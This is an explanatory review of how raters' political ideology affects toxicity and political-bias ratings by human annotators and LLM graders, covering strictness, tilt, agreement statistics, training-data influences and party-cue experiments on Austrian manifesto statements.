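# Rater ideology and reliability when AI systems grade political bias

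## Rating text for toxicity and political bias

Rating a text means reading it and giving it a label or score, such as "toxic", "in favor of a policy" or "slightly slanted". Social scientists have long paid people to do this, and they call people who label a whole dataset annotators. Internet companies adopted the practice to build filters for toxic comments, which are insulting or hostile enough to drive others out of a discussion. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work. An LLM that scores another model's output against written criteria is called an LLM grader, and the criteria and scale together are its rubric. AI companies use LLM graders to measure political bias in their own products.

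In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement between annotators, Xu and Jurgens (2026) report that people's political and racial attitudes correlate with how toxic they judge a text to be. LLM graders learn from text and judgements that people produced, so their scores may also reflect those people's political views.

### One pair of answers, three raters

Suppose one user asks a chatbot to argue for a wealth tax, and another asks it to argue for cutting the top rate of income tax. The two answers have the same length, the same number of arguments, one caveat each and equally loaded adjectives. A Democrat, a Republican and an LLM grader then score each answer for political bias, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). All the numbers are invented.

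| Rater | Wealth-tax answer | Tax-cut answer | Average | Tax-cut score minus wealth-tax score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 0 | 2 | 1 | +2 |
| Republican | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| LLM grader | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | +1 |

The first answer favours the left and the second favours the right. The three raters would probably agree on this direction, which is the text's slant. Their scores measure bias severity, which is how strongly a text is slanted or unfair in either direction.

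The Republican's scores average 2 and the Democrat's average 1. Strictness is a general tendency to give higher severity scores than other raters give to the same texts. It may have nothing to do with politics. Xu and Jurgens cite work that links agreeable and conscientious personalities with lenient scoring. If one rater scores everything, strictness does little harm to a comparison because it raises both sides' scores alike. But if a strict rater scores one chatbot and a lenient rater scores another, the first chatbot will look more biased just because its rater was stricter.

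The last column shows political tilt, a rater's tendency to score equivalent texts differently depending on which side the texts favour or attack. The Democrat tilts by 2 points against the right-wing answer, the Republican by 2 points against the left-wing one, and the LLM grader by 1 point in the same direction as the Democrat. Averaging the two partisans' scores gives both answers 1.5, which cancels the tilts, but 1.5 may still be the wrong severity.

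The grader's one-point gap could also be due to chance. If it graded the same answers again with the same instructions, the tax-cut answer might get a 1. Variation with no pattern is called random error, and it is common in people too. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A one-point gap on one pair of answers is therefore very weak evidence of tilt, but the same average gap over several hundred pairs would be hard to attribute to chance.

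### What agreement can and cannot tell

Reliability is how consistent ratings stay when the rater, the run or the wording of the instructions changes. Validity is how well ratings measure what their users claim they measure. Evaluators often support claims of reliability with chance-corrected statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which measure how much raters agree beyond what their overall label frequencies would produce by chance.

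In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) argue that agreement among annotators does not prove that a label is correct. They sort ratings by whether the text has a single correct reading and whether the annotators agree. They also ran a survey experiment on annotators in the Netherlands and the United States.

When a party says immigration should be made more difficult, the statement has one correct reading, and annotators who all find it are in valid agreement. If some or all of them miss it, the cause is either error from misunderstanding the task or bias from their own politics.

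A party's statement that many immigrants are crossing the border makes no explicit demand, but a reader who knows the party may reasonably infer what it wants. Annotators who disagree about the statement may all be reasoning well, and van der Velden and colleagues follow earlier work in calling this valid disagreement. Annotators may also agree only because the project recruited people who think alike, in which case a different group would have produced a different label. Van der Velden and colleagues call such agreement within an unrepresentative sample "annotator sample bias."

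The scheme is hard to use because a table of ratings shows whether the raters agreed, but not whether the text has one correct reading. Somebody has to judge that separately. Suppose the wealth-tax answer above says that the rich should pay their "fair share". The Republican's 3 and the Democrat's 0 are a valid disagreement if the Republican recognises a campaign slogan where the Democrat sees ordinary moral language. The same ratings could also come from bias, if the Republican gave the 3 simply out of dislike for wealth taxes.

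Raters can agree closely and still share a political bias. If the Republican and the LLM grader were replaced with two more Democrats who also score the answers 0 and 2, the three raters would agree perfectly, but each would tilt by 2 points. Adding a hundred similar raters would average out the random error but leave the tilt unchanged.

Something like this may have happened with LLM graders. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used three models from three companies to score political answers from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Khetan and Khetan chose these models because their own early tests had placed the three at different points on the political spectrum. The graders agreed closely, with kappa between 0.84 and 0.91. But one of the control texts, which was written to be balanced, scored +15.5 on average, with a standard deviation of only 1.59.

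If that text really was balanced, all three graders erred in the same direction by almost the same amount. But it was a single text, and it may have leaned left a little, which the graders' agreement cannot rule out. The scores for the other controls, −62.3 for the right-wing text and +50.1 for the left-wing one, also don't fit a constant shift to the left.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends that social scientists who use LLMs as annotators check the errors for each class of text separately, against a sample with trusted labels. A grader that is right 90% of the time can still make errors that all disadvantage the same side.

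### Three targets of a bias rating

Calling a rating wrong requires knowing what the right rating would be, but political bias has no agreed definition and there is no consensus on how to measure it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which describes how the company tests its Claude models, acknowledges this. A rating can measure how biased readers perceive a text to be, whether the text treats both sides equally, or how far it departs from the facts. These measures can give different results for the same text.

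If the goal is to measure perceived bias, the Democrat's 0 and the Republican's 3 are both correct, provided each rater reported honestly. The raters' tilt is part of the finding, so it matters whom the evaluator asks, and an LLM grader can at best predict what those people would have said. Khetan and Khetan cite a survey of this kind, in which over 10,000 Americans found nearly all of 24 models left-leaning. Van der Velden and colleagues similarly distinguish research on what a text's author meant from research on how an audience interprets it. They think a single correct label may suit research on the author's meaning but is a problem for research on audiences.

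If the target is equal treatment, the same tilt is an error, because mirrored answers should get equal scores. Anthropic tests for equal treatment by sending a model paired requests from opposing political perspectives and having an LLM grader check whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and evidence. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter test to international conflicts. They describe an invented violation of international law, ask a model to analyse it, then swap the names of the two countries and ask again. An LLM grader compares the two answers on five dimensions, such as loaded wording and the assignment of responsibility. Each dimension gets 0 to 3 points, where 1 means a small difference with the same conclusions and 3 means a significant one, such as different legal conclusions from identical facts.

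Any two long answers differ somewhat, so Abboud and colleagues also tested pairs of fictional countries and pairs without recent conflicts as controls. All seven models scored 0.50 to 2.11 points worse, out of 15, on countries in conflict or tension than on these controls. The researchers also checked the grader with a second model, with the country names hidden, and with two human annotators on 50 pairs. Policies cannot be swapped as cleanly as country names, because the evidence for a wealth tax is different from the evidence for a tax cut. Two equally honest answers may differ for that reason alone.

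The third target is accuracy. If the revenue figures in the wealth-tax answer were made up, the Republican's 3 might be the best score in the table, whatever the rater's motive. Accuracy and equal treatment can conflict. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) removed the political content they had found in the training data, then trained scoring models solely to rate true statements above false ones. In 11 of 12 cases, the models still scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones on the same topics. Fulay and colleagues could not identify the cause. A text can also be accurate but slanted, through its choice of which facts to mention.

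Part of the dispute is whether a political slant is a fault at all. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual training aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. On that view, successful training can be expected to produce a left slant. An evaluator whose standard is equal treatment would still count that slant as bias.

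### How human judgements reach an LLM grader

People's judgements influence an LLM grader through at least four sources: the web text it is first trained on, the labelled datasets developers add, the preference ratings used in training, and the rubric.

Web text is the largest source. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three openly documented model families. Only about 5% of documents in the early training data had a political leaning, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by at least 1.66 to 1 in every dataset. The ratio reached about 6 to 1 in the smaller datasets from later training. Stances in the data and in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.88. That figure is based on eight policy issues, and Ceron and colleagues say it does not show causation.

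An older experiment provides better evidence about cause. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues gave copies of the same small models extra training on left-wing or right-wing news and Reddit posts. The copies generally moved in the expected direction on a political questionnaire, mostly by small amounts. The researchers then trained copies of one model to detect hate speech and misinformation, using identical labelled data for each. The detectors performed about equally well overall but differed significantly in how they treated different identity groups and partisan media. Since a detector is a kind of rater, this shows that political tilt in training data can carry over into ratings, at least in models of that size and period.

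Later training may not remove such differences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score a chatbot's answers during training. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about freedom and success, while those built on Google's Gemma favored words about love and friendship, even when the preference data were identical. These are not party positions, and the experiment did not test whether a partisan leaning would persist in the same way, though that is plausible.

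Training on a small dataset can give a model's writing a political slant. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, factually defensible answers. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on unrelated topics such as criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. The average shifts were 0.19 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a set meant to be balanced moved the model to the right. However, a language model wrote the training answers, and Graham and colleagues did not ask the altered models to grade anything. The study therefore does not show that annotators' politics pass through their toxicity labels into an LLM grader's bias scores, though this is plausible.

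Fulay and colleagues tested three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences, and all three scored left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones. The people who supplied the preferences did not necessarily cause these models' left-leaning tilt, since training on truthfulness alone had a similar result.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, isolated the effect of who the raters were. They had 1,095 Americans and Germans rate chatbot answers to gender-related prompts, then trained separate copies of seven models on the liberals' and the conservatives' ratings. Liberals had given the answers lower marks for emotional awareness, and the models trained on their ratings were slightly more emotionally aware. The same training had no significant effect on toxicity. Training on ratings can therefore carry raters'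 politics into a model, though the effect here was small and on one trait. Neither study measured the effect on scores for political bias.

The rubric is the most direct route, because the evaluator writes down what counts as bias. In Anthropic's example, models would rarely pass if both answers had to use a word like "although" in exactly the same position, while a rubric that compared only length would miss persuasive wording. Such choices change how strict the grading is. A rubric could plausibly also favour one political side, for instance by penalising appeals to tradition but not appeals to equality, though Anthropic's example does not demonstrate this.

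In Anthropic's set-up, the same idea of fairness can influence both the grader and the rubric. The company trains Claude towards traits of even-handedness it has chosen, then uses Claude to grade even-handedness by a rubric it wrote. It repeated part of the grading with OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a sensible check on the effect of Claude's training but not on the rubric, because GPT-5 applied the same one.

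## Annotators' politics and their toxicity labels

Most of the evidence on raters' politics comes from toxicity studies that also asked the annotators about themselves. Much of the later work builds on *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), which found that more conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

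Sap and colleagues ran two online studies in which Americans rated how offensive and how racist they found social media posts. The researchers wanted people's own perceptions, so they did not define toxicity for them. The posts were of three kinds. Anti-Black posts expressed racial prejudice, sometimes politely, as in "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference." Posts in African American English used dialects that are common among Black Americans but also spoken by other people. Vulgar posts, such as a complaint about mosquito bites, contained swearwords that insulted no group.

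Participants also filled in seven attitude scales covering support for unrestricted speech, belief that hate speech does harm, racist beliefs, traditionalism, insistence on "correct" English, empathy and altruism. The racist-beliefs scale measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of racial minorities.

In one study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, five of each kind. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing toxicity datasets, with six raters per post, which is closer to how such datasets are usually made. In the table below, a plus sign means conservatives gave higher ratings than liberals. The 15-post results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The 571-post results are regression coefficients, so their sizes can't be compared with those of the correlations.

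| Kind of post | Rating | 15 posts, 641 raters | 571 posts, 173 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | Offensive | −0.374 | not significant |
| Anti-Black | Racist | −0.441 | not significant |
| African American English | Offensive | not significant | +0.143 |
| African American English | Racist | +0.076 (borderline) | +0.206 |
| Vulgar only | Offensive | +0.171 | not in the main analysis |

Conservatives gave lower toxicity ratings to one kind of post and higher ratings to the other two, so a difference in overall strictness cannot explain the pattern. But the ratings do not establish political tilt, because none of the posts came in matched left-wing and right-wing versions.

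The well-known finding about conservatism and toxicity ratings combines results from two studies. The link between conservatism and lower ratings for anti-Black posts is strong in the study with 15 posts but not significant in the one with 571. The link between conservatism and ratings of African American English is significant only in the study with 571. That study also included posts with a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and conservatives rated these as much more racist than liberals did (coefficient 0.465).

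Specific beliefs predicted the ratings of anti-Black posts better than general politics did. In the 15-post study, racism ratings correlated at −0.574 with the racist-beliefs scale and at +0.528 with belief in the harm of hate speech. The racist-beliefs scale also remained significant with 571 posts. But the scale and the posts overlap in content, so the correlation may partly come from measuring the same opinion twice. For example, someone who denies that racial inequality exists will probably also see little wrong with a post asking why there is no white history month.

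Black and white raters gave fairly similar ratings in the 15-post study. On average, Black raters scored the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters scored them 3.59. The two groups' ratings of posts in African American English did not differ significantly.

### From labels to classifiers

Sap and colleagues then compared their raters with Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of people low in such beliefs, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). For posts in African American English, its scores were closer to the ratings of women than of men, and closer to those of people who insist on "correct" English.

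Sap and colleagues conclude that the detector underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as raters with racist beliefs do. The correlations only weakly support this conclusion, because they compare the order in which the detector and the raters rank posts, not how high the scores are. A detector could rank posts like one group and still score every post higher than that group does. Sap and colleagues call this part a pilot study.

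*Hope vs. Hate* (2025) gives more direct evidence that classifiers learn raters' politics. Its researchers collected labels for comments on LGBTQ+ news from Republicans, Democrats and independents. Even on this subject, raters' disagreements followed political leaning more than sexual orientation. The researchers then trained a separate model on each group's labels. The models agreed with each other more than the people had, but some of the political difference remained. Models without this training also matched Republicans' labels less well than Democrats' or independents'. An LLM grader's scores may therefore be closer to some raters' views than to others' even before anyone writes a rubric.

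### Other labels and other samples

*A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* (Madhyastha, Founta and Specia, 2023) reports the largest raw gap between left- and right-leaning raters. Three left-leaning, three centrist and three right-leaning raters labelled each of 500 Reddit comments that moderators had removed. At least two of the three left-leaning raters called a comment toxic in 27.4% of cases, compared with 23.4% for centrists and 10.2% for right-leaning raters.

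Other raters then judged the same comments together with the title and image of the original post. The left-leaning figure rose to 34.8% and the right-leaning one fell to 4.8%. Disagreement was wider with the added context, but because different people rated the two versions, some of the change may be due to who took part.

Majority votes can also make a gap look bigger than it is among individual raters. Without context, at least one right-leaning rater called the comment toxic in 46.4% of cases, not far below the 55.0% for left-leaning raters.

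Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues found in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) that annotators' political ideology and affiliation also shaped their labels for posts about the 2024 US election. They had only 34 annotators, so a few unusual people could have had a large effect. The definition of hate speech may matter too, because the instructions included false statements that damage a person's reputation. Election posts contain many attacks on politicians, and conservatives may object to these as readily as liberals do.

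Labels for political slant also vary with the rater's politics. Shen and Rosé (2021), in *What Sounds “Right” to Me?*, showed 158 American annotators pairs of Reddit posts about the same person, organisation or ideology. One post came from a left-leaning author and the other from a right-leaning author, with each author's leaning inferred from the communities where they were active. The annotators had to pick which post someone on a given side was more likely to have written.

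Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, was 0.73 on easy screening pairs but only 0.39 on the 630 main pairs. Left-leaning and right-leaning annotators disagreed more often than any other two groups, especially about prominent subjects such as Joe Biden, Nancy Pelosi and the Republican Party.

Shen and Rosé also found that annotators were less likely to think that explicit abuse of an opponent came from their own side. For example, a right-leaning annotator was less likely than a liberal one to think that a post calling Biden a "pedophile" came from the right. They suggest that people may not want their own side to look bad. If so, annotators can misjudge which side a text came from even when it is blunt.

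Annotators with the same political leaning did not agree much more than annotators overall, though. Alpha was 0.43 among left-leaning annotators and 0.37 among right-leaning ones, both close to the overall figure, so much of the disagreement was between people on the same side.

*When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) extends the evidence to images and another language. Annotators labelled images from the United States and texts from the Netherlands on a range of tasks. In both cases, annotators' gender and political identity were significantly associated with their labels. The paper also considers remedies such as weighting labels to match a target population.

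### How much of the variation politics explains

A statistically significant difference between groups can still be small. Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of variation in one that the other accounts for. In the 15-post study by Sap and colleagues, politics accounted for about 19% of the variation in how racist people found the anti-Black posts, about 3% in how offensive they found the vulgar posts, and under 1% in how racist they found the posts in African American English.

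These shares apply to each person's average over five posts. Single labels also vary with the post and with random error, so politics probably explains less of their variation.

Studies of whole datasets often find weaker effects, partly because they handle repeated ratings differently. Suppose ten conservatives and ten liberals each rate 100 posts, and two of the conservatives are extremely lenient. An analysis that treats the 2,000 labels as independent may find a highly significant political difference, even though two people account for it. A multilevel model avoids this by estimating a separate baseline strictness for each rater. A political difference is then significant only if it is large relative to the ordinary differences between individuals.

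In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) applied such a model to datasets of harmful language, with separate baselines for raters and texts. One dataset contained 1,500 Reddit comments that 262 annotators had rated for offensiveness. No annotator trait, including politics, had a clear effect by itself. Five of the seven effects that remained were features of the text, such as the number of hateful words. The other two combined a rater trait with a text feature. Older raters reacted more strongly to hateful words, and men and women differed on texts that named people.

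In a second dataset, on hate speech, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself either. Earlier researchers had found such effects in the Reddit data, and Maurer and colleagues think the separate baselines may explain the difference.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports a similar result for tweets. A model that allowed for differences between annotators and between tweets performed much better than one that used only demographic traits, and it showed no significant effect of gender.

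Neither result rules out an effect of annotators' politics. Maurer and colleagues used a method that pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero, which is sensible when testing thousands of possible effects but can hide a modest real one. They also found that annotators' attitudes played a strong role across their analyses, though the patterns varied considerably between datasets. The finding about attitudes fits the results of Sap and colleagues, in which beliefs about race and speech predicted ratings better than a liberal–conservative scale did.

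### Ratings that split into camps

Average toxicity ratings can hide a split between two camps of annotators. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) measure such splits, which they call polarization, and test how far differences between annotator groups explain them.

The starting point is a score that is 0 when the ratings have a single peak and 1 when they form distinct, equally high peaks. The score is the largest rise in frequency from one rating to the next, moving away from the most common rating, divided by the frequency of the most common rating. Suppose 20 people rate a comment from 1 to 5. Ten choose 1, two choose 2, nobody chooses 3, two choose 4 and six choose 5. The largest rise is from two people to six, so the score is 4 divided by 10, or 0.4.

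If gender explains a split in a comment's ratings, the ratings among women alone and among men alone should be less divided than the ratings in random groups of the same size. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos make this comparison for each comment and then average over the dataset, because pooling the ratings first could cancel out opposite splits on different comments.

Some disagreements among raters cannot be traced to any group. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos checked every possible subgroup of three or more raters in two datasets with only about five or six raters per comment. For some comments, every subgroup was still divided.

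For example, if five people give ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, any group of three or more of them will have a score of at least 0.5. The division may then reflect the small number of ratings more than the people. In two other datasets, with about 70 or more raters per item, there was always some undivided subgroup.

Race had significant scores on the researchers' new measure in three of the four datasets, and gender did in two. The researchers report results for politics in only one dataset, where conservatives scored 0.055, liberals −0.042 and independents −0.061. None of these scores was significant, while Black annotators in the same dataset scored 0.207, which was significant.

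The paper's formula and its explanation of the scores contradict each other on what positive and negative scores mean, so the results for race and gender are hard to interpret. This does not affect the finding that the political scores were close to zero.

The test of politics was fairly weak. The dataset had about five raters per comment, but Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that reliable results may require up to 20. The measure is also designed to detect separate clusters of ratings, so it could miss a general shift. If every conservative rated comments half a point lower than a similar liberal did, the ratings might still have a single peak.

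### Agreement on the order, disagreement on the threshold

Surveys about content moderation ask what a platform should remove, which is a slightly different question from what is toxic. But they have larger and more representative samples than most annotation studies, and they can distinguish two kinds of disagreement. Partisans may disagree about which posts are worst, or they may rank the posts alike but disagree about how bad a post must be to warrant removal.

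Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) found mostly the second kind in *Illusory interparty disagreement*. In December 2023 they showed 3,357 Americans descriptions of hateful posts and asked whether they would remove the posts or deactivate the account. The researchers randomly varied the group targeted, the poster's party and position in society, and the severity of the language, from criticism to incitement.

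Both parties were more likely to act against posts that targeted Black or Jewish people than against posts that targeted white people. Both also became stricter as the language became more severe. The main exception was that only Democrats prioritized posts targeting Palestinians over posts targeting white people. The party of the post's author made no significant difference to either side.

The parties differed much more in how much they would remove. Democrats were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to act against most kinds of post, and the gap reached 24.9 points for removing dehumanising posts. Democrats were also more likely to act against posts targeting white people and posts written by Democrats, so the difference seems to be one of strictness, with little political bias.

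Democrats and Republicans did not realise how similar their priorities for removing posts were. Democrats underestimated how often Republicans would remove posts targeting Black people and overestimated how often they would remove posts targeting white people. Republicans greatly underestimated Democrats' willingness to remove antisemitic posts.

Annotators from different parties may disagree more than the participants did, because participants read a description that already stated how severe the posts were, whereas an annotator has to decide whether a particular sentence is dehumanising. Annotators could agree that dehumanising posts are worse than rude ones and still disagree about which posts are dehumanising.

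Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues used more realistic material, showing 2,622 Germans and Americans mock-ups of hateful messages. The type and severity of the message again mattered most, but the researchers also found signs that partisans favoured their own side.

Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) show in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* how much a difference in strictness can matter. They gave 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two false news headlines each, one that suited the respondent's own party and one that suited the other, and told everyone that fact-checkers had found the headlines false.

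Democrats wanted the platform to remove a headline 69% of the time, and Republicans 34%. Among Democrats, 29% said removal would be censorship, compared with 65% of Republicans.

Appel and colleagues considered three explanations for the partisan gap over removing false headlines. People might disagree about the facts, protect headlines that help their party, or have different general views on removal. Disagreement about the facts was not the main reason, because the gap stayed about the same among people who accepted that the headlines were false.

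Democrats showed some favouritism, wanting to remove 75% of the headlines that suited Republicans and 64% of those that suited their own party. This difference fell to 7 points among Democrats who agreed that the headlines were false, the researchers write in The Conversation. Republicans treated both kinds of headline alike. Most of the gap between the parties therefore came from different general views on removal, which is close to what Solomon and colleagues found for hate speech.

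So the two surveys conflict less than their titles suggest. People who rank texts in the same order can still give very different yes-or-no labels if their thresholds differ, and majority voting can widen the difference. Suppose a panel of three Democrats and a panel of three Republicans voted on whether to remove false headlines, with each person voting independently at the rates Appel and colleagues found. The Democratic panel would remove about 77% of the headlines and the Republican panel about 27%. Majority voting alone would widen the gap from 35 points to 50.

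### Limits of comparing groups

Researchers cannot randomly assign people's politics, so conservative and liberal annotators also differ in other ways, such as age, race, education and religion. Recruitment can strengthen the link between politics and these traits. In their 571-post study, Sap and colleagues sought two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters for each post, which ties politics to race. Madhyastha and colleagues studied gender, age and politics in separate experiments on different comments, so the gap they found between political groups may partly reflect age or gender. It may also reflect nationality, since their raters came from an international workforce.

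Statistical adjustment helps, but researchers have to decide which traits count as part of politics. If religious people tend both to be conservative and to dislike swearing, adjusting for religion will shrink the political difference in ratings of vulgar posts. That is appropriate for testing whether political identity itself changes ratings, but not for estimating how a mostly liberal group's labels would differ from a mostly conservative group's, because the conservative group would also be more religious. Experiments that randomly change the party named beside a statement can avoid some of these problems, but they cannot randomly assign the raters' own politics either.

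Annotators also choose to take part. In the 15-post study, 59% of participants were liberal and 29% conservative, even though the researchers had screened for political diversity. Conservatives who do paid online tasks may differ from other conservatives, and people who find hateful posts upsetting may avoid such work. Appel and colleagues used a panel designed to represent American adults, so their result is easier to generalise.

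Many projects recruit annotators without considering their politics. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used six annotators in Germany to label anti-immigrant comments on TikTok and did not screen them for political orientation, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. Even if their politics had been known, six people would hardly have been enough to compare labels by political orientation.

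Although groups differ on average, an evaluator who knows only that a rater is conservative also cannot predict that person's scores with much confidence. Xu and Jurgens warn against inferring individual behaviour from group averages, and note that demographic traits do not consistently explain labels on less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are. Even for the anti-Black posts in the 15-post study, the liberal–conservative scale explained only about a fifth of the variation in racism ratings.

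A difference between groups also doesn't show which group is right. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether posts about groups such as Muslims, women and Black Americans were toxic. Members of the group concerned and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, though they tended to miss harm in posts about Asians. Suvarna and colleagues treat the members' judgement as correct. That is reasonable for their question, whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about, but it is a decision about whose view counts, which the ratings can't prove right.

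The same rule would work badly for political bias. Raters from each party would judge the texts that attack their own party. If Democrats were also the stricter raters, as they were in the surveys on removal, a chatbot that treated both parties equally would seem more hostile to Democrats.

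## Experiments that change who a statement is attributed to

A party cue is a party name or other source label attached to a statement. Annotators often see one, because a speech has a speaker and an article has a publisher. An LLM grader may see the name of a party, company or file along with the text it scores. To test whether the cue changes the rating, researchers keep the text the same and vary the name.

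Comparing texts that different parties really wrote would not show whether attribution itself affects ratings, because the texts can differ in other ways. In *Exploring the Jungle of Bias* (2023), a language model gave Democratic debaters higher average scores than Republican ones, but at least part of that gap probably came from other attributes that differed between the two groups. Likewise, annotators who call most of an anti-immigration party's statements hostile to immigration may be reading them correctly.

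Random assignment removes this problem. If a researcher randomly assigns a party's name to each of 200 statements, friendly and hostile statements will appear about equally often under every name. If the ratings then differ between names by more than chance would produce, the names must be the cause. A researcher can also show a language model every statement under every name, because the model has no memory of earlier requests, whereas a person would notice the repetition.

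### Ten coders and 200 Austrian statements

Several later studies build on the experiment in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, 2017). Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer took 200 statements about immigration and integration from Austrian election manifestos published between 1986 and 2013. They removed the original party labels and randomly gave each statement one of four party names or none. The parties were the left-wing Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party and the radical-right Freedom Party.

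For example, the Greens' statement "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could become "We Greens stand for..." or "We Freedomites stand for...". Ten annotators, called coders in political science, each rated all 200 statements as positive, negative, or neutral/unclear towards immigration and multiculturalism.

The coders rated statements more positively when they saw the Greens' name and more negatively when they saw the Freedom Party's. The names of the two mainstream parties had no detectable effect, though the experiment's 2,000 ratings may have been too few to detect a small one.

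Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer suggest that coders rely on the party name when a statement is ambiguous. The statistics in their online appendix support this only indirectly. Their model places each statement on a continuous scale from hostile to friendly, with two cut-offs separating the three labels, and a party name shifts the statement along that scale. The shift was not significantly larger for ambiguous statements than for clear ones. But the same shift changes more labels among statements that are already close to a cut-off, so ambiguous statements may still account for most of the changed labels.

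### The same statements on four language models

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and two Meta models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Each model labelled all 200 statements with each of the four party names and with no name, for a total of 1,000 labels. The researchers repeated this ten times with the models' randomness setting at its minimum, then used each model's most frequent label.

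On average, the Greens' name raised the share of "positive" labels by 13.9 percentage points, and the Freedom Party's name raised the share of "negative" labels by 17.2 points. Among the mainstream parties, the Social Democrats' name raised the share of "positive" labels by 6.7 points. The People's Party's name made labels slightly more negative (by about 2 points, converted from the published coefficient), but this effect was significant only when the analysis allowed for differences between statements.

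Random error can't explain these shifts, because the models were consistent across their ten runs. Krippendorff's alpha between a model's runs was mostly around 0.8 or higher, and close to 1 for the Llama models. Agreement with the human coders was much lower, at 0.56 for Llama 3.1, 0.55 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for GPT-3.5.

GPT-4o's agreement with people also depended on the party name. Alpha was 0.68 for statements under the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 for the same statements under the Freedom Party's. A researcher who validated GPT-4o only on Social Democratic texts would have greatly overestimated how well it matched people on Freedom Party texts.

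Vallejo Vera and Driggers told the models to ignore the party, but the effect remained. With this instruction, the models labeled statements attributed to the Greens and the Social Democrats even more positively than they had with the original prompt. Asking the models to answer as an average citizen, or as one with little information, had a similar result.

The effect depended on the topic. The researchers repeated the test with 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive issues. The labels for these statements did not differ systematically between party names, although GPT-3.5 gave more negative labels when a statement included any party name. A party name seems to matter most on topics where the party has a well-known position.

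All four models date from 2024 or earlier, since they appear in an earlier version of the study, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024). Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the experiment on 2026 models, so its percentages are weak evidence of how strongly a current grader reacts to party names.

### Whether models amplify the human effect

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that models rely on party names more than people do. The table shows their regression coefficients, which measure how much a name shifts the log-odds of a more positive label. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. "Statement effects" means that the analysis gave each statement its own baseline.

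| Party name | People, with statement effects | Models, without statement effects | Models, with statement effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 0.96 | 0.56 | 2.37 |
| Social Democrats | −0.01 | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| People's Party | 0.01 | −0.09 | −0.40 |
| Freedom Party | −0.75 | −0.72 | −2.93 |

These numbers could support opposite conclusions, even though both columns for the models describe the same labels. The Greens' name seems to influence models about two and a half times as much as it influences people when the analysis includes statement effects, but less than it influences people when the analysis leaves them out.

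The coefficients become about four times as large once the analysis accounts for each statement's content, because the size of a log-odds coefficient depends on how much unexplained variation remains in the ratings. A model gives the same statement nearly the same label every time, so accounting for content leaves little variation unexplained.

Suppose a party name makes both a person and a model call 20 more statements in every 100 positive. The model always changes its answer on the same 20 borderline statements, while the person is less consistent and becomes 20 percentage points more likely to call each statement positive. The average change is the same, but the model's coefficient will be far larger because its probability of calling those 20 statements positive rose from almost zero to almost one.

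Changes in probability, averaged over all statements, are a fairer comparison. For the models, these are the 13.9 and 17.2 points above. For people, the appendix by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer allows a rough estimate. It gives coefficients of 0.632 for the Greens and −0.457 for the Freedom Party from a probit model, which uses the normal curve in place of log-odds. The variance between statements is 7.103. To average over statements, one divides each coefficient by the square root of 1 plus this variance:

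0.632 / √(1 + 7.103) ≈ 0.22 and 0.457 / √(1 + 7.103) ≈ 0.16

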